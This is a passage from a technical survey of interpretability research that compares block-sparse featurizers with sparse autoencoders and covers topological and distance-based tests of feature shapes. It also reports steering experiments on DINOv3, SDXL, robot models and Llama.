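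Fel and colleagues generated 128-dimensional activations from 128 factors. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen factors, without noise. The factors' embedding dimensions add up to about 237, which exceeds 128, so this test involves superposition, unlike the similar one by Bhalla and colleagues.

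The researchers matched each factor to the block whose activity best predicted when the factor was present. They then measured how much of the variance in the factor's true contribution was reconstructed by that block alone. An SAE has no blocks, so they matched each factor to its best-fitting latents, using as many latents as the factor had embedding dimensions.

They also tested the mixture of factor analysers and SMixAE, two methods developed for language models. SMixAE, by Francel, is an autoencoder that passes each group of latents through a small bottleneck. An oracle that knew the true subspaces provided an upper limit.

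| Method | Average R² | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | |
| The three BSFs | 0.93–0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The SAE may have kept the manifolds despite its low score, by spreading them over more latents than the score allows. The average also includes line segments, which suit an SAE. If the SAE recovered them perfectly, its average for the curved factors was only about 0.06.

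Fel and colleagues made two changes to repair SMixAE. They removed its rectifier so that coordinates could be negative, and they selected the longest groups separately for each activation. They report only the combined effect of these changes.

A more basic problem with the mixture is that its responsibilities must add up to one even when two concepts are both fully present, because they are the probabilities that each region produced the activation. Suppose an activation is (1, 1), where the first coordinate comes from a weekday and the second from a colour. A region for weekdays reconstructs it as (1, 0) and a region for colours as (0, 1), since each region is fitted as if no other were involved. If both fit equally well, each has a responsibility of ½, and the combined reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1).

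With four factors and an even split, each contribution would shrink to a quarter of its true size, giving an R² of about 0.44. This is in the same range as the 0.38 that Fel and colleagues measured. The mixture could instead use a separate region for each combination, but it would need about 10.7 million regions to cover every choice of four factors from 128.

The repair keeps the subspaces the mixture has learned, selects the few that best fit each activation, and finds their coordinates jointly by least squares. It sometimes adds brief further training. The score of 0.88 suggests that the learned subspaces were largely sound but the mixture combined them badly. Fel and colleagues describe the repair as a heuristic because it no longer uses the probability model the mixture was trained on.

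The test favours BSFs because its data follow the assumptions behind them. Fel and colleagues also report each method at its best settings from a sweep. The results show that BSFs can recover manifolds that add together, but not whether a network's features add together.

### Features that still split

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a similar test on the Grassmannian design and got a lower score. They also used 128 factors in 128 dimensions, with four present at a time, and gave the BSF 256 blocks of three directions. In a second dataset, some factors tended to occur together. The table gives the average R², including for an SAE whose latents they grouped after training.

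| Method | Independent factors | Correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, better of two grouping methods | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping the latents recovered much of what the SAE had broken up, but it worked less well when factors were correlated, because the grouping depends on which latents are active together. The BSF didn't have this problem, since it forms its blocks while learning to reconstruct the activations.

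However, some factors still split between two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs with different random starting weights and counted how many blocks each factor needed for an R² above 0.8. The counts were one, two or more than eight. Every factor fitted in a single block in at least one of the ten runs, so none was inherently too complex for a block. Using 128 or 512 blocks didn't prevent the splitting, and every factor split when eight blocks were active instead of four.

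The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the factor's subspace, whereas the latents of a shattered SAE cover different places along the manifold. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the factor at about the same time, and their subspaces became more similar, then moved apart. By then each block reconstructed something the other missed, so training didn't favor removing either. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand why this happens.

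The remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks in order of length and skips any that overlap too much with a block already chosen, so the winning block has to reconstruct the factor alone. If the overlap between two blocks later becomes large enough, the one that has won more often keeps the factor permanently. With this method, the BSF recovered 90% of the manifolds in the correlated data well, up from 77%.

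Splitting also occurs in real models. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that links images to text, and removed blocks to see which image categories this affected. Most features were split across blocks, so they had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect. They describe these experiments only briefly, but the result suggests that one block may not contain everything a model represents about a concept.

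### Counting the bits

For real activations, Fel and colleagues needed a way to compare dictionaries without knowing the true features. Reconstruction error is a poor guide, because it falls whenever one adds blocks or makes them larger. They instead use description length, the number of bits needed to send an activation to someone with a chosen accuracy. It has four parts:

- which k of the G blocks are on, which takes log₂ of the number of possible choices
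- the coordinates in those blocks
- the remaining error, down to the chosen accuracy
- the dictionary itself, divided over all the activations it serves

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 blocks of three directions each, and 10 blocks are active. Specifying which blocks are active takes about 78 bits. For an SAE with the same 3,000 directions and 30 active latents, it takes about 239 bits, because each latent must be specified separately rather than in groups of three. Both codes also include 30 coordinates. However, the SAE can combine any 30 directions, so it may need fewer active latents to reach the same accuracy. Specifying eight active latents would take about 77 bits, roughly the same as specifying the 10 blocks.

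To choose a target accuracy, the researchers rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and tested how well linear probes still worked. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until the R² of the rounded activations fell below about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its performance.

At an accuracy of 0.8, the Grassmannian design gave shorter descriptions than an SAE for every number of blocks and active blocks that Fel and colleagues tried. The best block size was between 2 and 4, and shrank as the number of blocks grew. For the vanilla design, the best size was between 1 and 3, so in some settings blocks had no advantage. Description length changed little near the best block size, and Fel and colleagues consider only the general direction of the effect reliable.

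In this comparison, unlike the example of 78 and 239 bits, the number of units and the number of active units stay fixed along each curve while the block size increases from one. Naming the active units therefore takes the same number of bits in the SAE and the BSF, so the saving must come from a smaller remaining error. But a BSF with blocks of three has three times as many directions and active coordinates as the SAE. The text does not report a direct comparison with an SAE that matches the BSF in both. That comparison would show more clearly whether the saving comes from grouping the directions or from having more of them.

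### How many dimensions a block uses

A block with room for 16 dimensions may use only a few. Fel and colleagues measured how many a block uses with the stable rank, which is the total variance of the block's coordinates divided by the variance along their main direction. It is 1 for a line through the origin, 2 for a circle and 3 for a sphere. In DINOv3, the average was around 3, even for blocks of 16 dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun add in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that the stable rank of individual blocks rarely exceeded 4, and suggest that this may be because images show a three-dimensional world.

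The answer depends on the measure, though, because stable rank gives little weight to directions with small variance. The researchers also calculated the effective rank, which depends on how evenly the variance is spread and gives smaller directions more weight. For blocks of 16 dimensions, the effective rank was about 10 in the vanilla and Grassmannian designs, but less than 3 in the group lasso design. The claim that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions is therefore reasonable for their main variation, but smaller blocks could leave out something the model uses.

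Users still have to set the block size by hand, and every block in a dictionary has the same size. In a synthetic test, Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three unrelated line segments in one block. They then tried mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, but all four rules they tested for selecting blocks failed. The standard rule selected larger blocks too often because their coordinate vectors tend to be longer. With a correction for size, it selected the smallest blocks too often. Once a block of the wrong size had learned a feature, moving the feature to another block would have raised the error for a long time, so training didn't move it.

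### Curves in InceptionV1

Some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 respond to curved lines at particular orientations. Cammarata and colleagues described these neurons in 2020, and Gorton later used SAEs to find detectors for the orientations they had missed. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks and found one block that was active at every orientation.

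Fel and colleagues showed the model synthetic curves rotated through 360° and recorded the block's contribution at each angle. They then split this contribution into waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles per turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first wave distinguishes all orientations, the second repeats after half a turn, and the third repeats after a third of a turn. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons that respond the same way to a curve and to that curve rotated by 180°. According to Fel and colleagues, these neurons respond to the second wave.

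Any closed curve can be written as a sum of waves, so Fel and colleagues checked whether the block or random noise could have produced the higher ones. They kept only the first wave in the block's input, replaced the rest with noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third waves then held only 0.04% of the variance each, which is good evidence that the higher waves come from InceptionV1. There may be a simple reason for them, since a group of detectors that each respond to a narrow range of angles will produce higher waves automatically, much like the ripples in Haiku's character count. The researchers did not remove or alter individual waves, so we don't know whether InceptionV1 uses them separately.

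This block also shows the limits of stable rank. If the first wave's variance is split evenly between the two directions of its plane, the block's stable rank is at most about 3.4, while the first three waves need six dimensions and the curve's intrinsic dimension is one.

### Lighting and shadow in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues looked for blocks in DINOv3 that represent a physical property of a scene. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They then ranked blocks by how closely their contributions varied with the lighting. One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another followed the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for all twelve objects, so neither depends on a particular object.

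To display a block, the researchers run PCA on its contributions and turn the first three components into red, green and blue. Each image patch's colour then shows its position within the block, while the block's length shows how strongly the feature is present. PCA is needed because the block's own axes are arbitrary, so two BSFs could learn the same subspace with different axes. The principal components give a consistent view of the block, but they need not correspond to separate properties such as brightness and direction.

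The renderer controls the lighting, so the researchers could compare the blocks with known values. At every sun height, the length of the sunlight block followed the true brightness as the sun moved around the object. This is clear evidence that DINOv3 represents illumination, but weaker evidence that it needs a multidimensional feature to do so, because length is a single number and an SAE latent could follow it too. Fel and colleagues say an SAE would split lighting among many latents, but they do not report testing one on these scenes. They also chose and displayed the two blocks using the same twelve models.

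Two broader comparisons did include SAEs. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the researchers found the single block or latent that best detected it. Blocks did better, although the test fitted a direction within each block, which gave larger blocks more freedom to match a category. Blocks also changed less from one image patch to the next. With 64 active units, the activity maps of four-dimensional blocks were about five times as smooth as those of single directions. One would expect this if a block stays on while the position within it changes, whereas an SAE switches between latents.

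### Steering SDXL

SDXL generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in several steps. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks on one of its layers and found a block for pretzels. They prompted the model for a pretzel, set the block to a point taken from real activations, and kept it there for four denoising steps. Different points produced pretzels with different twists and braids.

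They also tried moving through a block systematically. Its points form a curved cloud, so they fitted a Kohonen map, a flexible grid that follows the cloud while keeping neighbouring grid points close together. They then generated an image for each grid point. The brim, crown and orientation of hats changed gradually across the grid, as did the milk pattern and cup in images of coffee. The grid's two axes have no particular meaning, because the fit determines only which points are neighbours.

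The evidence for this control is almost entirely images. Fel and colleagues argue that staying in the dense part of the cloud keeps the activations close to normal ones, but they report no measurements of image quality or of how predictable the changes are. They also do not compare the edits with equally large changes in a random subspace or along SAE latents. The prompts already specify the object, so the images show that the block affects its appearance, but not that it controls whether the object appears.

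### Steering a robot

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) provides the measurements that the SDXL experiments lack. It studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers trained vanilla BSFs with three-dimensional blocks and matching SAEs on about 52 million activations.

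In the main test, the instruction named one of two objects on a table, and the edit was meant to make the robot reach for the other. An automatic search selected a small set of blocks or latents, and the researchers then tested that set on new scenes. They measured the change in the robot's path as a percentage of the change produced by patching the full activations.

| Place of the edit | Blocks used | Effect with blocks | Latents used | Effect with latents |
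|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for the object, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image tokens, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Token used to predict the action, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks were clearly worse in the image tokens, where one might have expected them to help most. Counting the edits in blocks understates their size, because each block has three coordinates. The edits changed about 6, 61 and 3 coordinates with blocks, compared with 3.5, 36 and 1 with latents.

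The researchers then applied an edit to the object's name throughout entire episodes in which the robot had to put the object in a basket. The robot put the substituted object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials (93.3%) when the edit used blocks, and in 45 of 60 (75.0%) when it used latents. This is the strongest evidence so far that blocks can help with steering. However, the edit mainly replaces one object with another, so it does not test movement along a continuous feature.

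With 16-dimensional blocks, the average stable rank was about 5.3 in the robot model, higher than in DINOv3. A block size chosen for one kind of model may therefore not suit another.

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is a poor match for language and video, and expect features that are hierarchical or change over time to need other kinds of units, but they do not test this. Two other results don't settle whether blocks suit language. In the robot models, which process language as well as images, blocks worked slightly better than latents at the word for the object. On GPT-2, SASA reconstructed activations slightly less well than a TopK SAE.

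### Guiding blocks with labelled objects

A BSF lets each concept span several dimensions, but its training doesn't ensure that a concept stays in one block. Chang and Krutsylo address this by adding labels. Their Guided Group Featurizer (GGF) is a vanilla BSF trained on DINOv3 with object outlines from the COCO image collection.

Training begins by collecting the image patches that lie mostly on one category of object, such as birds. The directions that account for most of these patches' squared length become the starting directions of one block. After a period of ordinary training, the method assigns blocks to each category and minimises

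L = L_reconstruction + λ_C L_contrast + λ_D L_detection.

The contrast term trains one block to reconstruct the difference between the average activation on an object and the average on the patches around it. The detection term trains a block so that its length predicts which patches lie on the object. Training also adjusts the weights on the two terms. The outlines are needed only during training.

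Chang and Krutsylo measured Capture, the share of the difference between an object and its surroundings that one block reconstructs. They also used average precision to measure how well a block's length ranks patches on the object above other patches. The table gives results in percent for 4,096 blocks of 12 directions.

| Training | Capture | Average precision | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
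| Reconstruction only | 21.4 | 51.7 | 80.4 |
| Starting directions from outlines | 23.6 | 68.6 | 79.6 |
| Also with object losses, fixed weights | 42.3 | 74.6 | 77.3 |
| Full GGF | 42.8 | 74.8 | 76.9 |

The starting directions mainly improved localisation, while the object losses nearly doubled Capture. Adjusting the weights during training added little. Along with these gains, explained variance fell by about 3.5 percentage points. Capture was likely to improve somewhat, because the contrast loss trains for almost the same quantity. Even after guidance, one block reconstructed less than half of the difference, so much of the information about an object remained outside that block.

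Chang and Krutsylo also tested whether each block had a consistent meaning. For dictionaries with 75 blocks, AI reviewers judged whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block shared a specific object type, part or material. The reviewers found a match in 93.4% of pairs for GGF, 67.9% for a vanilla BSF trained with the same object losses, and 59.9% for one trained without labels. A second AI model gave lower scores overall but also ranked GGF first. Chang and Krutsylo did not report human judgments.

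The most informative test used categories whose labels the researchers withheld from guidance. They used separate labelled images to choose the best block for each category and set a threshold that gave about 5% false positives. One GGF block then detected 66.1% of the image crops containing the category, compared with 59.2% for the vanilla BSF with object losses and 57.2% for the one without labels. GGF's advantage was smaller in locating the object within the image, with an average precision of 22.9% compared with 22.2% for the BSF with object losses. Guidance therefore seems to help somewhat with categories it didn't include, although objects from those categories could still appear in the training images.

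## Testing the shape of a feature with topology and distances

Researchers found most of the circles and curves described so far by looking at plots of two or three principal components. The separability and mixture indices of Engels and colleagues test whether a feature splits into parts, but they do not distinguish a circle from a sphere or a line. Researchers can use persistent homology to look for holes in a cloud of activations without using labels. If labels are available, they can also compare the distances between activations with the distances expected for a particular shape.

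### Loops that appear and fill in

Persistent homology starts with only the points and gradually increases a distance threshold from zero. It joins two points with an edge once the threshold reaches the distance between them, and fills in a triangle once all three of its edges are present. A loop appears when edges close around an empty region, and ends when triangles cover that region. The method records the thresholds at which each loop appears and ends. Loops that last over a wide range of thresholds suggest a real hole, while short-lived ones often come from noise.

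The seven days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, have only three distances between them: 0.87 for neighbours, 1.56 for days two apart and 1.95 for days three apart.

| Distance | Edges | Triangles | Independent triangles | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.56 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 1.95 | 21 | 35 | 15 | 0 |

When the distance threshold reaches 0.87, the edges form a ring. At 1.56, the triangles form a band that leaves the centre open. At 1.95, every day is joined to every other and the triangles fill the hole, so the loop lasts from 0.87 to 1.95.

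The last column counts the dimensions of the first homology group,

H₁ = ker ∂₁ / im ∂₂,

where ∂₁ takes an edge to its endpoints and ∂₂ takes a triangle to its three edges. The kernel of ∂₁ contains the combinations of edges that close up, and the image of ∂₂ contains those that triangles fill. Once all the points are connected, the number of loops is the number of edges, minus the number of points, plus one, minus the number of independent triangles (those whose outlines are not combinations of the others). At 1.56, this gives 14 − 7 + 1 − 7 = 1.

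In a one-hot code with directions of length one, every pair of days is 1.41 apart. All 21 edges and 35 triangles appear at once, so no loop forms. Persistent homology can therefore distinguish a ring of seven points from seven unrelated directions.

The same procedure finds hollow spaces by also filling in tetrahedra. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) lists the resulting counts, called Betti numbers, for several shapes. A circle has one connected piece, one loop and no hollow space (1, 1, 0), while a torus has (1, 2, 1). A disc, a line and a single clump of points all have (1, 0, 0). Persistent homology can provide evidence for a circle or a hollow surface, but it can't confirm that years form a line.

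The number of points also matters.

| Evenly spaced points | Loop appears | Loop fills in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 1.95 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 1.73 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 1.75 | 27.9 |

A circle of four seasons is therefore much harder to tell from noise than a circle of 100 hues. Uneven spacing makes this worse, because a loop can't close until the distance for connecting points reaches its largest gap. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, a post about a personal research project, gives an example with 20 points scattered around a circle. Their loop appears at a distance of 0.85 and disappears at 1.79, whereas 20 evenly spaced points would form one at 0.31.

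### Searches in language models

Most studies that use persistent homology on language models apply it to whole clouds of activations, and few test single features. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) follows such clouds in four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters during fine-tuning for helpful or harmless answers. *Hidden Holes* (2024) tracks the number of holes as language models train, and *TopoSteer* (2026) uses topology to choose a layer for steering. A hole in a cloud of mixed activations could come from many features at once, so these results don't establish the shape of any one concept. *On the geometry and topology of representations* comes closer to a single feature by testing groups of neurons that share a frequency, but in networks trained only on modular addition.

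The project post is the most direct attempt to find single features. It uses the clustering procedure of Engels and colleagues but replaces visual inspection with a "ring score" computed from the first 20 principal components. The score is high when one loop lasts much longer than the rest. One version measures how long the loop lasts relative to the width of the point cloud, and another divides the distance at which the loop fills in by the distance at which it appears.

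The search of 1,000 clusters didn't find the circles of weekdays, months or years. One cluster with a p-value below 0.05 on both versions of the score responded mainly to the beginnings of documents, and its cloud had several small loops instead of one large one. These p-values are weak evidence because the post compares each cluster's score with the scores of all the clusters, so about 5% will fall below 0.05 whatever the SAE has learned.

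The failure is also weak evidence against persistent homology. The search used only a million tokens and an existing SAE, and no cluster consisted of explicit weekday or month tokens, so there may have been no weekday circle to detect. A better first test would apply the ring score to the clusters in which Engels and colleagues had already found circles.

### From a loop to an angle

Persistent cohomology, a closely related method, can also give each point an angle around a loop. It assigns a change in angle to every edge so that the changes add up to one full turn around the loop, then spreads the changes as smoothly as possible. The method is established in neuroscience. The software toolkit *CANNs* (2026), for example, uses one such angle for cells that track the direction of an animal's head and two for grid cells, which track its position.

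The angle around a detected loop has no label, so a loop among the activations of weekday prompts could represent the day, the time of day, or something else that varies in the prompts. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) addresses this with a method called CIRCOL. The user supplies a list of known circular variables, and CIRCOL computes how many times each one winds around each detected loop. It then selects a set of variables that accounts for all the loops and varies as little as possible between nearby points.

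Suppose the days lie around a ring in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. Persistent homology would find the same loop as before, but the calendar angle would wind around it twice, so the angle's squared change per step would be four times as large as on a ring in calendar order. CIRCOL could therefore detect the wrong order. Grande and Meilă tested CIRCOL on synthetic data, molecular simulations and recordings of head-direction cells, but not on language models.

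### Comparing shapes by their distances

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) presents SMDS, a method that expresses each candidate shape as a set of distances between labels. For dates, let y run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, and let δ be the absolute difference between two values of y. The distance between two dates is δ on a line, 2 sin(πδ/2) on a semicircle, and 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) on a circle. For clusters, the distance is 0 if the labels are equal and 1 otherwise.

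| Dates compared | Line | Semicircle | Circle | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January and 2 April | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1 January and 2 July | 0.50 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 1 January and 31 December | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

For each shape, SMDS looks for a linear projection W, usually to three dimensions, that reproduces these distances. It minimises

Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )²,

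where the sum runs over pairs of activations. It then measures the misfit, called stress, on activations that it did not use to fit W:

S = Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ) )² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)².

SMDS selects the shape with the lowest stress. Unlike persistent homology, it can distinguish a line from a semicircle, or a linear scale from a logarithmic one.

Tiblias and colleagues tested seven shapes on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described three people's actions and asked which person fitted a description. The table gives the shape that won most often on each of seven tasks.

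| Information in the prompt | Question | Best shape | Models, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Who was first? | Circle | 7 |
| Date | Who was born in a given season? | Clusters | 8 |
| Time of day | Who was last? | Circle | 7 |
| Time of day | Which part of the day? | Clusters | 8 |
| Duration | Whose workshop ends first? | Logarithmic line | 8 |
| Frequency | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line | 8 |
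| Historical event, 1900–2000 | Who is the oldest? | Semicircle | 6 |

At the end of the prompt, the same dates formed a circle for some questions and clusters for others, so a feature may not have one shape throughout a model. In a separate test with cities, a sphere fitted better in all three models than a flat map, a cylinder or a fourth shape based on geodesic distances.

The scores for different shapes were often close, but when Tiblias and colleagues repeated the comparison on 500 resampled datasets, the leading shape in each task was statistically distinguishable from the others. This shows that the ranking is repeatable, but not that the leading shape is the true one, because the true shape may not have been tested. The logarithmic lines need particular caution because, as Tiblias and colleagues point out, the durations and frequencies in the prompts were spaced logarithmically.

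They also ran SMDS with randomised labels. For the duration task, −log S (higher is better) fell from 2.2–2.6 to about 0.5. If the logarithms are natural, the squared misfit rose from roughly 10% to 60% of the squared distances. SMDS therefore doesn't simply fit a shape to noise.

However, like the circular probe of Engels and colleagues, it could still create a shape from separate directions. It could place the seven days of a one-hot code exactly on a circle or a line, and new prompts with the same days would fit equally well. Stricter tests would be to leave out all the prompts for one day, or to shuffle the days' positions and give each day the same new position in every prompt.

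### Why smooth data form arches and loops

Even a real circle in the activations may arise only because the similarity between weekdays falls with the number of days between them. Suppose the similarity is 1 for the same day, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for days two apart and 0.125 for days three apart. PCA then divides the variance among three planes, which account for 60.6%, 22.7% and 16.7% of it. The first plane shows all seven days evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order.

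Now suppose the same similarities apply along a line, with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. The first component changes steadily from one end to the other. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle, or the reverse. Plotted against each other, they form an arch, which statisticians call the horseshoe effect. The ends may seem to bend toward each other even though the concept has no cycle, so an arch in a plot of years isn't evidence that the model represents time as circular.

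Persistent homology can distinguish these two cases if we apply it before PCA. The weekdays with a cycle form a loop that appears at a distance of 1.00 and disappears at 1.32, while those along the line never form one. But the loop is much less prominent than in the first plane alone, where the ratio of the two distances is 2.2 rather than 1.3, so projecting onto two principal components before running the test can make a circle look more convincing than it is.

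*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such curves from the statistics of text. It studies word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector based on how often it appears near other words. The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that how strongly two months are associated depends only on the time between them. For a cycle of evenly spaced words, the principal components must then be pairs of sine and cosine waves.

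They found that the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. In this case, the amplitude of the wave that completes n cycles per year is approximately

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) ),

where σ is the range of the association as a share of half a year. When σ is large, the first wave has about four times the variance of the second, which explains why a two-dimensional plot shows a circle. The higher waves bend the circle in further dimensions. For a sequence with two ends, such as years, the same approach gives an arch with ripples.

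Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and representations in language models both matched these predictions. Karkada and colleagues then removed the co-occurrences of months with other months from the Wikipedia statistics. With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months (excluding "May", which has other meanings) still formed a circle in the right order. Other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also carry information about the season. Karkada and colleagues could recover the order from a handful of strongly seasonal words, but not from number words.

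Word embeddings contain the circle of months even though they perform no calculation, so finding the same circle in a language model is not evidence that the model uses it for calendar arithmetic. This fits the finding that Llama 3.1 8B adds months in base 10. But the theory's fixed word statistics can't explain why the months become more circular in later layers when the context makes clear that "May" is a month. The derivation also doesn't directly apply to Haiku's character count, because the positions in a line are not words that co-occur in text.

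### Distance along the curve

Ripples complicate the comparison of distances, since two points may be close together in activation space but far apart along the curve. Modell and colleagues suggest that the distance along the curve is the one that corresponds to the concept. They assume that for nearby values z and z′, the cosine similarity of their unit vectors depends only on the distance between the values:

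cosine similarity = g(d(z, z′)²), where g is smooth and g′(0) < 0.

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small step d, this is approximately −2g′(0)d², so the length of the step is √(−2g′(0)) times d. Adding up many small steps gives

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × distance in the concept.

On a circle of radius one, g′(0) is −1/2 and the factor is 1. The factor is √2 for the rippled five-dimensional ring that Gurnee and colleagues used as an illustration. Despite the ripples, the length along that ring is proportional to the difference between the values.

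To test this on real activations, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, the order along the route had a rank correlation above 0.99 with calendar order. Recent years were further apart than earlier ones, so the distances did not fit an ordinary timeline. They fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when each year was placed at log(2019 − year). On this scale, the gap between 1989 and 1999 is 4.6 times the gap between 1900 and 1910.

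Persistent homology can't distinguish the logarithmic scale from the ordinary one, since both are lines with the years in the same order. But Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed, and chose 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year. Testing whether the date shifts in newer models would provide stronger evidence. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text embedding model, distances along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distances around the calendar. The fit for colours was weaker.

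The smoothness assumption conflicts with the exponential association in Karkada and colleagues' theory. If similarity falls exponentially with the distance d between two concept values, its slope changes abruptly at d = 0, so for nearby values the squared distance between their representations grows in proportion to d instead of d². Sampling the concept more finely would then increase the curve's measured length without limit. Keeping only the first few waves removes the problem, which may be one reason Modell and colleagues usually had to project onto a few components to get the distances to fit.

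One can also check whether the distances matter for the model's behavior by comparing them with differences in its output, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does.

### Noise, order and use

Noise is a serious problem in spaces with many dimensions. Suppose each activation is a point on a weekday circle of radius one plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The noise adds 15.4 to every squared distance on average, so the range of distances over which the loop persists shrinks from 0.87–1.95 to about 4.01–4.38. Averaging 100 activations per day reduces the added amount to 0.15 and makes the loop clear again, but leaves only seven points. Noise can also distort estimates of distance along a curve, because a single false link between two distant parts of the curve can create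 a shortcut that changes many of the estimates. Modell and colleagues say researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

The choice of distance can also hide a circle. Weekday activations vary in intensity, and if they extend to the centre, they fill the hole that persistent homology is used to detect. Scaling each activation to length one, as Modell and colleagues did, removes this variation. But it also gives weak activations, whose directions may be mostly noise, as much influence as strong ones.

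Topology also ignores the order of the labels, so a loop of scrambled weekdays passes the same test as one in calendar order. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) checked the order by finding the shortest closed route through the seven average weekday activations. The route followed the calendar for every weekday ring they fitted in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, which would be unlikely by chance.

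Gupta and colleagues then tested whether any activations lie on the arcs between the days, using Llama 3.1 8B for their main results. In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. With this much scatter, persistent homology might find no loop. But most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After they subtracted this shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the points formed seven separate clusters. If points had filled the arcs, a loop would have appeared at a much smaller distance than the gap between neighbouring days.

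Time of day didn't fill the arcs between days either. Changing the clock time in the prompt moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far outside the plane of the ring, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours. These results weaken the evidence from Engels and colleagues that "very late" on a given day moves the activation toward the next day because the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues did not test concepts with continuous values, such as colour, which may behave differently.

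Finally, a good fit doesn't mean that the model uses the shape, as GPT-2's calendar circles showed. Similarly, in Tiblias and colleagues' results for the duration task, the logarithmic line fitted almost as well in Llama 3.1 8B (a score of 2.99) as in the 70-billion-parameter version (3.19), but the smaller model answered 9% of the questions correctly and the larger one 62%.

Tiblias and colleagues therefore also added noise to the subspaces that SMDS had found in Llama 3.2 3B. Noise in just two dimensions at the date token reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model's accuracy evidently depends on the information in those two dimensions. But the result would be the same if the model extracted the date from them without using a circular structure.

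## Steering along a fitted curve

Researchers can test a feature's shape more directly by moving an activation along that shape and checking whether the output passes through the concept's values in order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this with weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They compare this method, which they call manifold steering, with moving the activation in a straight line.

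### Fitting two curves

The prompts ask for simple sums, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" or Bob's age if he is five years older than Alice. Wurgaft and colleagues took the activation at the last token in layer 28, near the end of the model, and fitted a curve in three steps:

1. Run PCA on the activations of all the prompts in a task, and keep 64 components.
2. Average the activations of all prompts that have the same correct answer. Two days after Monday and three days after Sunday both count toward the centroid for Wednesday.
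3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through every centroid. For weekdays and months the curve closes into a loop.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output consists of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The probabilities add up to one, so their square roots form a vector of length one, and each output becomes a point on a sphere. The distance between two outputs p and q is then the Hellinger distance,

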